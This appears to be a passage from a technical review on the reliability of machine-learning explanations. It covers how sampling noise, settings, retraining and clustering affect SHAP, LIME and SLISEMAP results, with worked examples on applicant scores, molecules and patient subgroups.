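For a tied applicant, a linear fit to normally distributed variants gives the first test a coefficient of 0.50 on average. The coefficient's standard deviation between runs is about 0.06 with 100 variants and about 0.006 with 10,000, halving each time the number of variants quadruples. But adding variants doesn't bring the average closer to the coefficient in g₁ (1) or g₂ (0).

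A method that selects one of the candidate models, such as SLISE, behaves differently. Suppose it had to choose between its two candidates for applicant B, g₁ and x₂ + 0.05. With random samples of 500 applicants, it would choose g₁ about 37% of the time. With samples of 100,000, it would almost never choose g₁, because x₂ + 0.05 fits slightly more applicants. The variation between runs would almost disappear, even though g₁ would still reproduce B's score exactly. Agreement between runs shows only that the method keeps selecting the same model, so the analyst has to test other local models on the case to find any others that fit.

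Noise can also change the order of the features even when it hardly changes their attributions. With all applicants as the reference, B's exact SHAP values are 0.26 for the first test and 0.22 for the second. If they are estimated from 100 random reference applicants, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.036. About 12% of runs would therefore rank the second test first, and two runs would rank different tests first about 21% of the time. With 1,600 reference applicants, the second test would practically never rank first.

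### How often SHAP's top features change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this kind of variation on four main datasets. German Credit and Give Me Some Credit cover borrowers, Diabetes covers patients, and ACS Income covers people from a US census survey. The black-box models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (another method that combines many trees) and two kinds of neural network, including the FT-Transformer, which adapts the architecture behind language models to tables.

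SHAP fills in missing features from a set of background rows taken from the training data. Hwang and colleagues used 100 rows, a common choice in SHAP's own tutorials. They ran each explanation five times, which gives ten pairs of runs per case. They used one seed to train the black-box model and another to choose the background rows, so they could vary either alone.

They compared the runs in several ways. The simplest is the ordinary distance between the two lists of attributions. Another, the top-k Jaccard distance, looks only at which k features have the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. If S and T are these sets in two runs, then

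distance = 1 − (number of features in both S and T) / (number of features in S or T).

Suppose the top three features for a loan are credit amount, duration and existing credits in one run, and credit amount, duration and savings in the other. The two lists contain four different features and share two of them, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The distance rises to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 if they share only one feature and to 1 if they share none. It is 0 if both lists have the same three features, even in a different order.

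The table shows how often two runs disagreed for the FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background rows and the trained model held fixed.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Different top three | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

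On the first two datasets, most changes affected the lower places in the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all agree even on the leading feature for 67.7% of borrowers. CTE, a method that selects more representative background rows, reduced disagreement between pairs of runs from 42.9% to 32.0%.

The explanations looked much more stable when measured by ordinary distance. Hwang and colleagues compared this distance with the distance between random ways of dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, and practically no pair of runs exceeded even the lowest value of this benchmark. But the benchmark was lenient: for Give Me Some Credit, their formula puts its lowest value at about 0.125, while a typical run was only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation based on all the training data. The benchmark for the top three features was so strict that any change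 in the set exceeded it. The two measures therefore gave different results partly because their benchmarks differed in strictness. The percentages in the table don't have this problem, because they only count changes.

Much of this variation is sampling noise, since it shrinks with larger backgrounds. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the top three on Give Me Some Credit differed in 19% of pairs instead of 49%. On Diabetes, using all the training data removed nearly all the disagreement, but on German Credit, 9% to 13% remained for the neural networks under most sampling methods. This is probably because SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions that 16 features can form, and the seed for the background rows did not control that sampling.

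Exact SHAP values are unique once the model, the case and the background are fixed. The different results that Hwang and colleagues call multiple valid explanations are therefore noisy estimates of one answer. By contrast, both of Applicant B's local models remain when the noise is gone.

### Settings, reference data and methods

To tell whether a new setting matters, the analyst needs to know how much the explanation varies under the old one. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation for a random forest that predicts income from census data. He kept the trained model fixed but rounded each person's age to the middle of its interval, using three, five or ten intervals. He then explained the predictions for the same 120 people with SHAP and LIME, and compared the change in age's attribution with a noise floor, the change from rerunning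 the original explanation with new seeds. The change exceeded the floor in all six versions of the test for SHAP, typically by a factor of 2.4 to 59, but in only two for LIME.

Rounding may still have affected LIME's other four results. Patel used the same seeds before and after rounding, so much of the noise cancels in that comparison. The noise floor comes from different seeds and includes all of the noise, so a real change could easily be smaller than the floor. A more sensitive test would repeat the comparison with several seeds and check whether the attribution always moves in the same direction.

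Changing only one thing is also hard. Rounding the ages left the trained model unchanged, but Patel shows that, for SHAP, it is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, using a background of people whose ages have also changed. With three equally wide intervals, everyone under about 41 became 29.

A setting can make an explanation more consistent across runs but move it further from the intended answer. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, runs agreed much better when the background data were cluster centres instead of random rows. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features found with cluster centres differed from those found with all the training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. More runs would not close this gap, because using cluster centres changes the average the borrower is compared with.

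LIME can be consistently wrong for a similar reason. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data with six regions and made three of eight features relevant in each. They then ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions, it mostly selected the features that separated the regions rather than the ones relevant within them. For one of these points, reducing the width to a tenth of its original value recovered the right features. Rerunning LIME at the original width would not have exposed the error.

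Disagreement between methods is weak evidence that more than one local model fits a case. Only one explanation fits Applicant A, yet SHAP gives her second test some credit and the gradient gives it none. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes to her results, while SHAP divides her advantage over the average applicant among the inputs. The comparison is fairer when the methods use the same neighbourhood and the same loss. If they still disagree after enough samples, the difference comes from how they fit the model, for example from the penalty.

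### Are explanations less stable near the decision boundary?

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, with explanations of confident ones, below 0.1 or above 0.9. Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more from run to run. But those of confident predictions varied too, and for several models on Give Me Some Credit they varied more. In an example from German Credit, the FT-Transformer gave an applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. No two runs gave the same top three features for her, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

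Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions of some confident predictions are so small and close together that a little noise reorders them. This would make sense for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers default. A predicted risk of 3% is close to the average, so SHAP has only a small difference to divide among ten features. But the experiment does not establish that this is the cause.

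Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, focus on the shape of the boundary. They give the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. If the decision boundary near them is very jagged, the gradient may name cholesterol as the main factor for one and sodium for the other. Their method, GPEC, therefore assigns more uncertainty to explanations near a complicated boundary. It works as follows:

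1. Find a sample of points on the decision boundary.
2. Measure the distance d between each pair of them along the boundary, and turn it into a similarity, exp(−λ·d). The number λ sets how quickly the similarity falls.
3. To compare two cases, average these similarities, giving more weight to boundary points near each case.
4. Use the similarities in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the explanation of a new case from those of known cases and gives a variance for the prediction. This variance is the uncertainty.

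If the boundary is straight, two points that are 1 apart are also 1 apart along the boundary, and with λ = 1 their similarity is 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the distance along it is 3, their similarity drops to 0.05. Explanations on a winding stretch therefore provide little information about each other.

The variance also includes the noise of the explanation method. With a single known explanation, and similarities scaled so that every case has a similarity of 1 to itself, the formula reduces to

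uncertainty = 1 − k² / (1 + σ²),

where k is the similarity between the known case and the new one, and σ² is the variance of the known explanation between runs. Without noise, a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. With k = 0.9 and σ² = 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.35. Running GPEC with the noise set to zero isolates the part that comes from the boundary, and subtracting that part from the total leaves the part that comes from the noise.

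On maps of two-feature models, GPEC's uncertainty was high where the boundary was complicated, whereas BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, described below, gave fairly uniform values. When Hill and colleagues made the black-box models progressively simpler, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on German Credit but hardly changed on the image dataset CIFAR-10. BayesSHAP's average uncertainty on German Credit stayed at about 0.02.

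These results show that GPEC responds to complicated boundaries, as it was designed to, but they are not direct evidence that the explanations it flags are unreliable. The formula for the variance uses only the noise and the positions of the known cases, not their explanations, so two known cases contribute the same uncertainty whether their explanations agree or contradict each other.

GPEC also misses rival local models if the boundary gives no hint of them. Suppose the log-odds of admission are

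min(3·x₁, max(x₁, x₂) + 1).

The decision boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0. An applicant with results of (3, 3) has log-odds of 4. Both 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂ fit her, and each continues to fit on its own side of the border. Nothing about the decision boundary distinguishes her from an applicant with only one explanation. GPEC also needs a classifier, so it could not explain the programme's scores.

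Closeness to the decision boundary is therefore a weak warning sign. It was associated with more sampling noise in most of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, but a confident prediction doesn't justify skipping the reruns. GPEC's uncertainty depends more on the shape of the boundary than on the distance to it.

### The intervals of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP add a margin of error to LIME and SHAP. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) treat f's output for each variant as the output of a linear model plus a random error, which may be larger for variants further from the case. Bayesian statistics then gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, called a *credible interval*. A 95% credible interval contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

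The intervals help in judging whether a sample is large enough. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the intervals from 100 variants overlapped so much that any of several features might have been the most important. With 2,000 variants, one feature clearly came first. Slack and colleagues also give a formula for the number of variants needed to reach a chosen interval width. Halving the width takes four times as many variants. For images of the digit 4, the number needed at the stricter levels of certainty ranged from 200 to 20,000 from one case to another.

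In a test of the intervals, BayesLIME's 95% intervals from 100 variants contained the coefficients calculated from 10,000 variants 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset and class. For BayesSHAP, the range was 88% to 98%. This is good agreement, but the target is the coefficient that LIME or SHAP itself would return with a very large sample. The test does not measure how well that coefficient describes f near the case.

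For a tied applicant, 10,000 variants would give an interval of about 0.49 to 0.51 for the first test's coefficient. A reader would reasonably conclude, with hardly any doubt, that the first test counts for half. Yet that coefficient is 1 in g₁ and 0 in g₂, both far outside the interval. More variants would only narrow the interval. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, like LIME and SHAP, may miss a strongly non-linear decision surface.

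Their framework does contain a clue, because it estimates the linear model's error separately. They prove that with more variants the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, while the error settles at whatever the linear model cannot capture. For the tied applicant and a width of 0.25, the mean squared error stays at about 0.011 however many variants there are. A narrow interval with a persistent error means that the method has estimated the coefficients precisely but the linear model doesn't fit well.

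The error alone is not enough to tell whether f bends sharply or curves smoothly. Repeating the fit with smaller widths helps. A smooth curve with a clear slope looks straighter close up, so its R² approaches 1 as the width shrinks. For the tied applicant, R² stays at about 0.73.

### Retraining the black-box model

All the tests so far keep the trained model fixed. If the programme retrains its model, the explanation may change because there is a new f to explain. Training usually involves randomness, and many different models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

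Correlated features make such changes likely. If each applicant in the training data got the same result on both tests, one training run might produce a model that uses only the first test, and another might produce an equally accurate model that uses only the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, different training runs can rank two correlated features in opposite orders. The exceptions include training procedures that always produce the same model and those with a built-in preference for certain features.

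Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of this randomness. They trained groups of 100 neural networks and varied only one source in each group: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or which units were temporarily switched off during training (dropout). They then compared the most important features of pairs of networks that were about equally accurate and predicted the same class for the same input. The four attribution methods they used, which included gradients, involve no random sampling, so the differences had to come from the networks. On tabular data, the important features generally differed most when the initial weights varied. On images, the effects of the three sources were much more similar.

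Sometimes the retrained models fall into a few groups. Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, trained 100 very simple networks on each of three small datasets and grouped those with similar accuracy by each feature's overall importance. They found two or three groups per dataset, but the groups depended on how importance was measured as well as on the models. Two measures grouped the same networks quite differently, with agreement of 0.07 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings.

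Switching to a different type of model can change the explanation too. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used 24 datasets to compare models that predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more than, for instance, a tree-based model and a linear one. One reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions, such as a second test that matters only if the first went badly. But two models can predict the same class with very different probabilities, so some of the disagreement may reflect those differences.

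A prediction that stays the same after retraining may still get a different explanation. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, take from earlier research the insight that predictions are more likely to stay the same across models if they are far from the decision boundary and withstand small changes to the input. But in Apicella and colleagues' comparison, each pair of networks agreed on the prediction by design, and their important features still differed.

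### Separating the models from the explanations

If the explanation method also involves random sampling, the analyst has to separate its noise from the differences between the trained models. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with a standard result, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between the models' average attributions + average variance between runs on one model.

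Explaining each retrained model once gives only the total. At least some models need two or more runs. Suppose two trained models give a feature these attributions:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.0008 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |

The variance of the two averages is 0.02. Each average contains some noise from its two runs, so we subtract half of 0.0008, which leaves 0.0196 for the difference between the models. That is 96% of the total variance of 0.0204, so a larger sample for the explanations would barely reduce the variation. In practice, two models are far too few for a reliable estimate.

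Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. This is plausible, since training runs tend to produce more similar models when there is plenty of data. But they varied only one seed at a time, so the comparison does not show exactly how much of the variation comes from each source.

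Which variance matters depends on the question. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explaining one fixed model from explaining what a training procedure learns from the data. A researcher who wants to know which test better predicts success in the programme should include the variation from retraining. Applicant B wants to know why she got her score, and only one model produced it, so the variation from retraining isn't relevant to her question.

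An analyst can check whether two conflicting explanations describe the same f by changing an input and comparing the black-box models' scores. Suppose one explanation of B's score uses the first test and the other uses the second, and the analyst raises B's second result to 1.20. If both explanations belong to the model that takes the better result, the only new score is 1.20, and the conflict is between local models. If they come from two retrained models, one using only the first test and the other only the second, the new scores are 1.05 and 1.20, and each explanation may be the only good one for its own model.

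## How to read one case inside a cluster of explanations

A dataset with 10,000 cases can produce 10,000 local models, far too many to read. Analysts therefore group similar local models and read one average model per group. These averages can summarise a black-box model well, but each case goes into only one group, even when two local models fit it, as they do for applicant B.

### How analysts form the clusters

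The usual tool is *k-means*. The analyst treats each local model as a list of coefficients and chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of the lists assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each final centre is the average model for its cluster.

K-means makes a *hard assignment*, which means it puts each case in exactly one cluster. It uses only the coefficients of the case's own local model and doesn't test whether another cluster's average would also fit. If SLISEMAP, which maps cases by their local models, has placed B among people who did better on the first test, her local model is close to g₁ and she lands near the centre of that cluster. Her position doesn't show that g₂ is off by only 0.05.

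ExplainReduce instead assigns each case to the selected model with the smallest loss. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating a new case as a possible outlier if its best model differs from that of similar cases. A case near an intersection can also meet this criterion. B and the applicant with the same two results in the opposite order get different models, although neither is unusual.

Many studies cluster SHAP values, which depend on both the feature values and how f uses them. With the average applicant as the baseline, B's SHAP values are 0.55 and 0.50, and the applicant with the reversed results has SHAP values of 0.50 and 0.55. The two would probably share a SHAP cluster, although their gradients point to different tests. Applicant A has SHAP values of 1.75 and 0.25, while an applicant with results of 0.2 and −1 has SHAP values of 0.2 and 0. These two applicants could easily fall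 into different SHAP clusters, although g₁ is exact for both.

According to *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), cases in one SHAP cluster have similar predictions for similar reasons. The predictions are similar because each case's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus a constant. Whether the reasons are similar depends on what the reader means by a reason. For example, the credit for B's score is split much like the credit for her mirror image's, but the two would benefit from different retakes.

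### Three datasets of molecules and particles

Seppäläinen and colleagues examined both the clusters and the position of individual cases in their study of physical data, using SLISEMAP on three datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Output to explain | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeckoQ | 31,637 organic molecules relevant to the atmosphere | Logarithm of the saturation vapour pressure | 7 |
| Particle jets | 10,000 jets from simulated proton collisions | Probability that a gluon, not a quark, produced the jet | 5 |
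| QM9 | 10,000 small organic molecules | Energy of the highest occupied electron orbital | 5 |

A molecule with a low saturation vapour pressure tends to condense, which helps particles form in the air. The pressures in GeckoQ come from a quantum-chemistry calculation, so that calculation serves as the black-box model f. For the jets, f is a random forest.

The average models made sense to specialists. In GeckoQ, the most negative coefficients generally belonged to groups of atoms that form hydrogen bonds, which hold molecules together in a liquid. In all the jet clusters, wider jets and jets with more particles were more gluon-like, as theory predicts. The clusters differed mainly in the size of the coefficients. ExplainReduce later selected four of 500 local models for the same jet data, and these four resembled the cluster averages.

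The number of clusters is partly the analyst's choice. Seppäläinen and colleagues chose seven for GeckoQ by looking at the map. For QM9, the 2023 preprint used four clusters and described the central one by the relatively high importance of triple bonds. The published version used five and described the central cluster by the relatively low importance of hydrogen bond donors. So a molecule's cluster and that cluster's description can change even if the molecule's local model does not.

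### Three measures of stability

*Permutation loss* checks whether SLISEMAP has found any connection between the features and the output. The analyst shuffles the outputs among the cases, runs SLISEMAP again, and divides the original loss by the new one. A ratio below 1 means the real data are easier to explain than the shuffled data.

*Local model stability* compares the local models from two samples of the same size. An algorithm pairs each model in the first set with one in the second so that the total distance between their coefficients is as small as possible. The measure is

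1 − (total distance of the best pairing) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all distances between the two sets divided by the number of models in each. Identical sets score 1. Suppose the models for four applicants are g₁, g₁, g₂, g₂ in one run and g₁, g₂, g₂, g₁ in the next. The score is 1, even though two applicants have swapped explanations, because the measure ignores which applicant each model belongs to. If the second run returns g₁ three times and g₂ once, the score falls to 0.5.

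*Neighbourhood stability* measures how much individual cases keep the same neighbours from one map to another. The analyst draws two samples that share half their cases and makes a map from each. For every shared case, the analyst lists the shared cases within a distance of 1 on each map, then divides the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. The measure is the average of these ratios.

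Suppose B and six other applicants are in both samples. Three of the six clearly did better on the first test and the other three on the second. B appears with the first group on one map and with the second group on the other. Each applicant counts as her own neighbour, because her distance from herself is 0.

| Applicant | On both lists | On at least one list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three in the first group | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
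| Each of the three in the second group | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 (herself) | 7 | 0.14 |

The neighbourhood stability is (6 · 0.75 + 0.14) / 7 = 0.66. The other six applicants kept their explanations, but their ratios also fell because B moved from one group to the other. With 50 applicants in each group instead of three, the average would be 0.97, but B's ratio would be only 0.01. The average can therefore be high even when one case's neighbours have changed completely.

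Many ambiguous cases together lower average neighbourhood stability. Suppose there are two large clusters of equal size, and 20% of all cases fit both and land in either at random on each map. Then 90% of cases stay in the same cluster from one map to the next, but average neighbourhood stability is only about 0.74 if all cases in a cluster are neighbours of one another.

In the preprint, lower values of both stability measures are better, so a reader should check which version a figure comes from.

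### Stable models, less stable neighbours

Seppäläinen and colleagues made ten maps for each measure and sample size and averaged the results. They also used data with shuffled outputs as a baseline for the stability measures. Permutation loss stayed below 1 on all three datasets. Local model stability quickly rose above the baseline as the samples grew, especially for the jets. Neighbourhood stability was reasonable for the jets but lower for both sets of molecules.

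They list three possible reasons for low neighbourhood stability:

- The new sample contains patterns that the old one missed, so the analyst needs more data.
- There is no meaningful structure to find.
- Many cases have alternative explanations that fit almost equally well, and a small change in the data switches them from one to another.

They favour the third reason for the molecules and add that the datasets and the models behind them may make the problem worse. The other two measures support this reading. New patterns would probably have changed the set of local models, and data without structure should not have done better than the shuffled data. But the study did not test how many molecules had a second-best explanation that fit almost as well. Neighbours can also change because the map rearranges points within a wide cluster, which leaves each molecule's explanation much the same.

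In the study, a local model fitted on average 69% of all jets within the chosen loss threshold, but only 24% of GeckoQ molecules and 25% of QM9 molecules. A larger share of the local models therefore fitted the average jet than the average molecule, yet the jets had steadier neighbours. This suggests that the number of fitting models does not fully explain the instability, which may depend more on how close the best two neighbourhoods are in loss.

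Seppäläinen and colleagues warn against relying on an individual molecule's cluster, and that warning still applies whatever the exact cause. It doesn't extend to the clusters' average models, because the overall set of local models was stable even for the molecules.

### What two clusters say about one molecule

Seppäläinen and colleagues looked closely at two GeckoQ clusters that were easy to tell apart on the map.

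| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 6 | All molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1,686 | 1,862 | 31,637 |
| Median vapour pressure (mbar) | 2.15 · 10⁻⁹ | 5.75 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.55 · 10⁻⁶ |

The median pressure in cluster 1 is about 2,700 times lower than in cluster 6. A larger share of the molecules in cluster 1 contain carboxylic acid or hydroxyl groups, while carbonylperoxyacid groups are more common in cluster 6. Hydroperoxide groups are about equally common in both. The counts and medians directly support these claims about groups of molecules. Carboxylic acids form strong hydrogen bonds, so they plausibly contribute to the low median in cluster 1.

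Being in cluster 1 doesn't mean that a molecule has a low pressure because of its acid groups. The molecule may not contain any, and half of the cluster has a pressure above the median. Even if it has both an acid group and a low pressure, a local model from another cluster might fit it equally well and give most of the weight to a different group.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of difference. K-means forms the clusters from the coefficients, which describe how much the pressure changes with each additional group, while the shares give the proportion of molecules that have the group. Two molecules with the same local model can have very different pressures if one contains three acid groups and the other none. To support the claim about a single molecule, a chemist could repeat the calculation for a similar molecule without the acid group and see how much the pressure rises.

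Seppäläinen and colleagues also warn that local models for cases in sparse areas of the map may be very different from the cluster average, and may overfit because few neighbours constrain them. Suppose a case has 20 neighbours at a distance of 3 and everyone else is too far away to count. Under SLISEMAP's weights, the case itself then carries about half of the total weight in its own fit. With 200 neighbours at a distance of 0.5, its share would be below 1%. With 15 features, a linear GeckoQ model has 16 coefficients to adjust and can easily match one heavily weighted molecule by accident.

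A molecule in a sparse area may have a single, unreliable explanation, while one in the middle of a dense cluster may have two good ones.

### Three checks for a single case

To find the **loss gap**, a reader can apply each cluster's average model, including its constant, to the case and subtract the smallest loss from the second smallest. In the running example, the gap is 2.25 for applicant A and 0.0025 for B. An average model may fit worse than the models it summarises, so it is sensible to try a few members of each cluster as well.

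SLISEMAP, the algorithm of Björklund and colleagues, already makes a similar comparison. To avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, it calculates how well the local models in each neighbourhood fit a case on average, and moves the case to the neighbourhood with the best fit. An analyst could save the average fit for the best neighbourhood in another cluster instead of discarding it.

To check whether a case changes cluster, the analyst can resample the data, repeat the whole analysis, and count how often the case returns to its original cluster. Cluster numbers can change between runs, so the analyst first has to match each new cluster with the old one it overlaps most. Another option is to record which pairs of cases stay together. *Clustering with Confidence* (2016) uses resampling in a similar way to find core clusters, groups whose members reliably end up together.

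*Adjacency Matrix Decomposition Clustering for Human Activity Data* (2024) uses a per-case score from Yu and colleagues (2019). The method clusters resampled data, assigns the original cases to the new centres, and gives each case a stability between 0 and 1. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.88, so some people's daily activity sequences were much less stable than the typical one. For explanations, the analyst has to refit the local models as well as repeat the clustering. If B's local model stays fixed at g₁, she will be assigned to the g₁ cluster every time, and the score will miss the main problem.

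A case that never moves in 20 reruns could still have a true switching rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. SLISEMAP also starts from a standard projection of the data rather than a random map, so it may repeatedly make the same choice even when the alternative is almost as good. A case with a small loss gap therefore remains ambiguous even if it never moves. If a case has a large gap but moves often, the clusters themselves are probably changing.

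A reader who asks about one feature can compare its coefficients in the best two models. If they nearly agree, it doesn't matter for that question which cluster the case belongs to.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two clusters of molecules have these average models for the logarithm (base 10) of the vapour pressure:

P: −2.0 − 3.0·acid − 1.0·hydroxyl − 1.5·hydroperoxide

Q: −2.9 − 1.0·acid − 2.0·hydroxyl − 1.5·hydroperoxide

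Each name stands for the number of groups of that kind in the molecule. Molecule M has two acid groups and one hydroperoxide group, and molecule N has one of each. The tolerance is 0.09, which allows an error of 0.3 in the logarithm, or about a factor of two in the pressure.

| | Molecule M | Molecule N |
|---|---|---|
| Output of f | −9.4 | −7.6 |
| Output of P | −9.5 | −7.5 |
| Output of Q | −6.4 | −7.4 |
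| Loss of P | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss of Q | 9.00 | 0.04 |
| Loss gap | 8.99 | 0.03 |
| Reruns in cluster P | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

Model P fits both molecules equally well, so its loss alone is no reason to treat them differently. The second model fits M badly, and M's cluster almost never changes. A reader can reasonably use model P to explain M, as long as P also fits similar molecules.

Both models fit N within the tolerance, and its cluster changes in almost half of the reruns. P predicts that removing the acid group would raise the pressure by a factor of 1,000, while Q predicts a factor of only 10. An analyst who reports either figure alone is choosing between them without good evidence. But even though N's cluster is uncertain, both models predict that removing the hydroperoxide group would raise the pressure by a factor of about 32.

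### Soft membership

Instead of assigning N to one cluster, the analyst could give it a degree of membership in each. A *mixture of regressions* does this by fitting several linear models together. It alternates between two steps, calculating each case's memberships from the errors of the models and refitting each model with the cases weighted by their memberships. With two models and normally distributed errors, the membership in the first is

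m₁ = w₁·exp(−r₁² / 2u²) / [w₁·exp(−r₁² / 2u²) + w₂·exp(−r₂² / 2u²)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the errors of the two models on the case, w₁ and w₂ are the overall shares of the clusters, and u is the typical size of an error.

For applicant B, the errors are 0 and 0.05. With equal shares and u = 0.1, she belongs 53% to the first cluster and 47% to the second, which describes her situation far better than a single label would. With u = 0.02, the split becomes 96% to 4%, although her results and the two models are the same.

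A mixture normally estimates u from the data. In the running example, g₁ and g₂ are exact on their own sides of the border, so the estimate would shrink towards zero and every applicant except the tied ones would have almost all her membership in one cluster. Fixing u at the largest error the reader would accept avoids this.

The same difficulty arises when memberships come from distances. *TASC*, a method for clustering patients' diagnosis histories, calculates the distance from a patient to a typical member of each cluster and turns the distances into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how even the probabilities are. If the distances to two clusters are 1 and 2, the nearer cluster gets 98% at a temperature of 0.25, 73% at 1 and 56% at 4. A membership of 73% therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the temperature and a reason for choosing it.

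Memberships always add up to 100%, so an even split between two models can mean that both fit or that neither does. For the applicant with results of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 on three tests, a mixture of only the first two single-test models would give 50% membership in each, although both miss her score by 1.5. Readers therefore need to see the losses beside the memberships.

High memberships also don't guarantee that the clusters are real. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) sorts survey respondents into five types. Across 20 resamples, respondents' largest memberships averaged 0.968. Yet the two smallest types, with 526 and 140 people, were sensitive to resampling, and the method found only four types on average. Each membership is conditional on the clusters found in that run, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the clusters themselves.

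With many features and few cases, membership probabilities can be misleadingly close to 0% or 100%. *Mapping Heterogeneity in Psychological Risk Among University Students Using Explainable Machine Learning* fits a mixture of three normal distributions to the SHAP values of 130 students, each with 2,556 features. Without restrictions, each distribution would have about 3.3 million variances and covariances to estimate. If the features were independent and each favoured the same cluster by only 1%, together they would favour it by about 100 billion to one. Real attributions are correlated and many may be zero, so the effect should be weaker, but a membership probability near 100% would still be poor evidence that a case clearly belongs to one cluster. The study repeated the analysis with the 20 most important features, which reduces the problem.

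This kind of mixture also compares a student's attributions with those of each cluster, but it never tests whether another cluster's explanation would fit her prediction. A mixture of regressions does test this, so it is the better choice for checking whether two local models fit one case.

### Subgroups of patients and customers

Medical researchers increasingly cluster SHAP values to look for subgroups of patients. In *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (2026), Zheng, Allam and colleagues trace the idea to Cooper and colleagues' work on COVID-19 symptoms. SHAP values put all features on a common scale and shrink those that hardly affect the prediction, which can make the subgroups easier to separate. In simulated patients with known subtypes, Zheng and colleagues recovered the subtypes better from SHAP values than from the original features. They then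 used the method to look for subtypes of delirium after surgery.

Most tests in this literature concern whole clusters. *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* compares several clustering algorithms and numbers of clusters by how well they separate participants' SHAP values, and selects a solution with clearly separated, interpretable subgroups. *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever* uses k-means to assign each patient to one of five clusters. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) interprets each cluster by its average SHAP values.

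Some studies form subgroups without clustering explanations. *Data-Driven Telecom Marketing Optimization* (2026) groups customers by features such as monthly charges and how long they have been customers. *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention* (2025) uses SHAP to explain why customers leave, but segments them by how recently, how often and how much they buy. *Predicting patient-related outcomes after atrial fibrillation ablation* includes patients' outcomes in a mixture model, which is closer to a mixture of regressions. It then trains a classifier on the resulting cluster labels, so each patient again has a single label.

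Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report unusually detailed figures on their clusters in *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features*, a study of brain scans from 171 women in Hong Kong. Their model predicts the volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that can indicate damage to small blood vessels. They ran k-means on the SHAP values and got three clusters.

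| Cluster | Women | Average silhouette | Overlap under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-dominant | 16 | 0.148 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative risk | 59 | 0.243 | 0.77 |
| Migraine-dominant | 96 | 0.308 | 0.58 |

The *silhouette* compares a woman's average distance from her own cluster with her average distance from the nearest other cluster. It is near 1 for a clear member, near 0 for someone on the edge, and negative for someone closer to the other cluster. The overlap is the number of women in both the original and the recreated cluster divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged over 1,000 resamples. If two clusters of 96 women each have an overlap of 0.58, they share only about 70 women.

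In a more reassuring check, Yang and colleagues reclustered only the 87 women between 38 and 60 and found close agreement with the original groups (0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical). But they used SHAP values from the same trained model, so the check did not test whether the explanations themselves would change.

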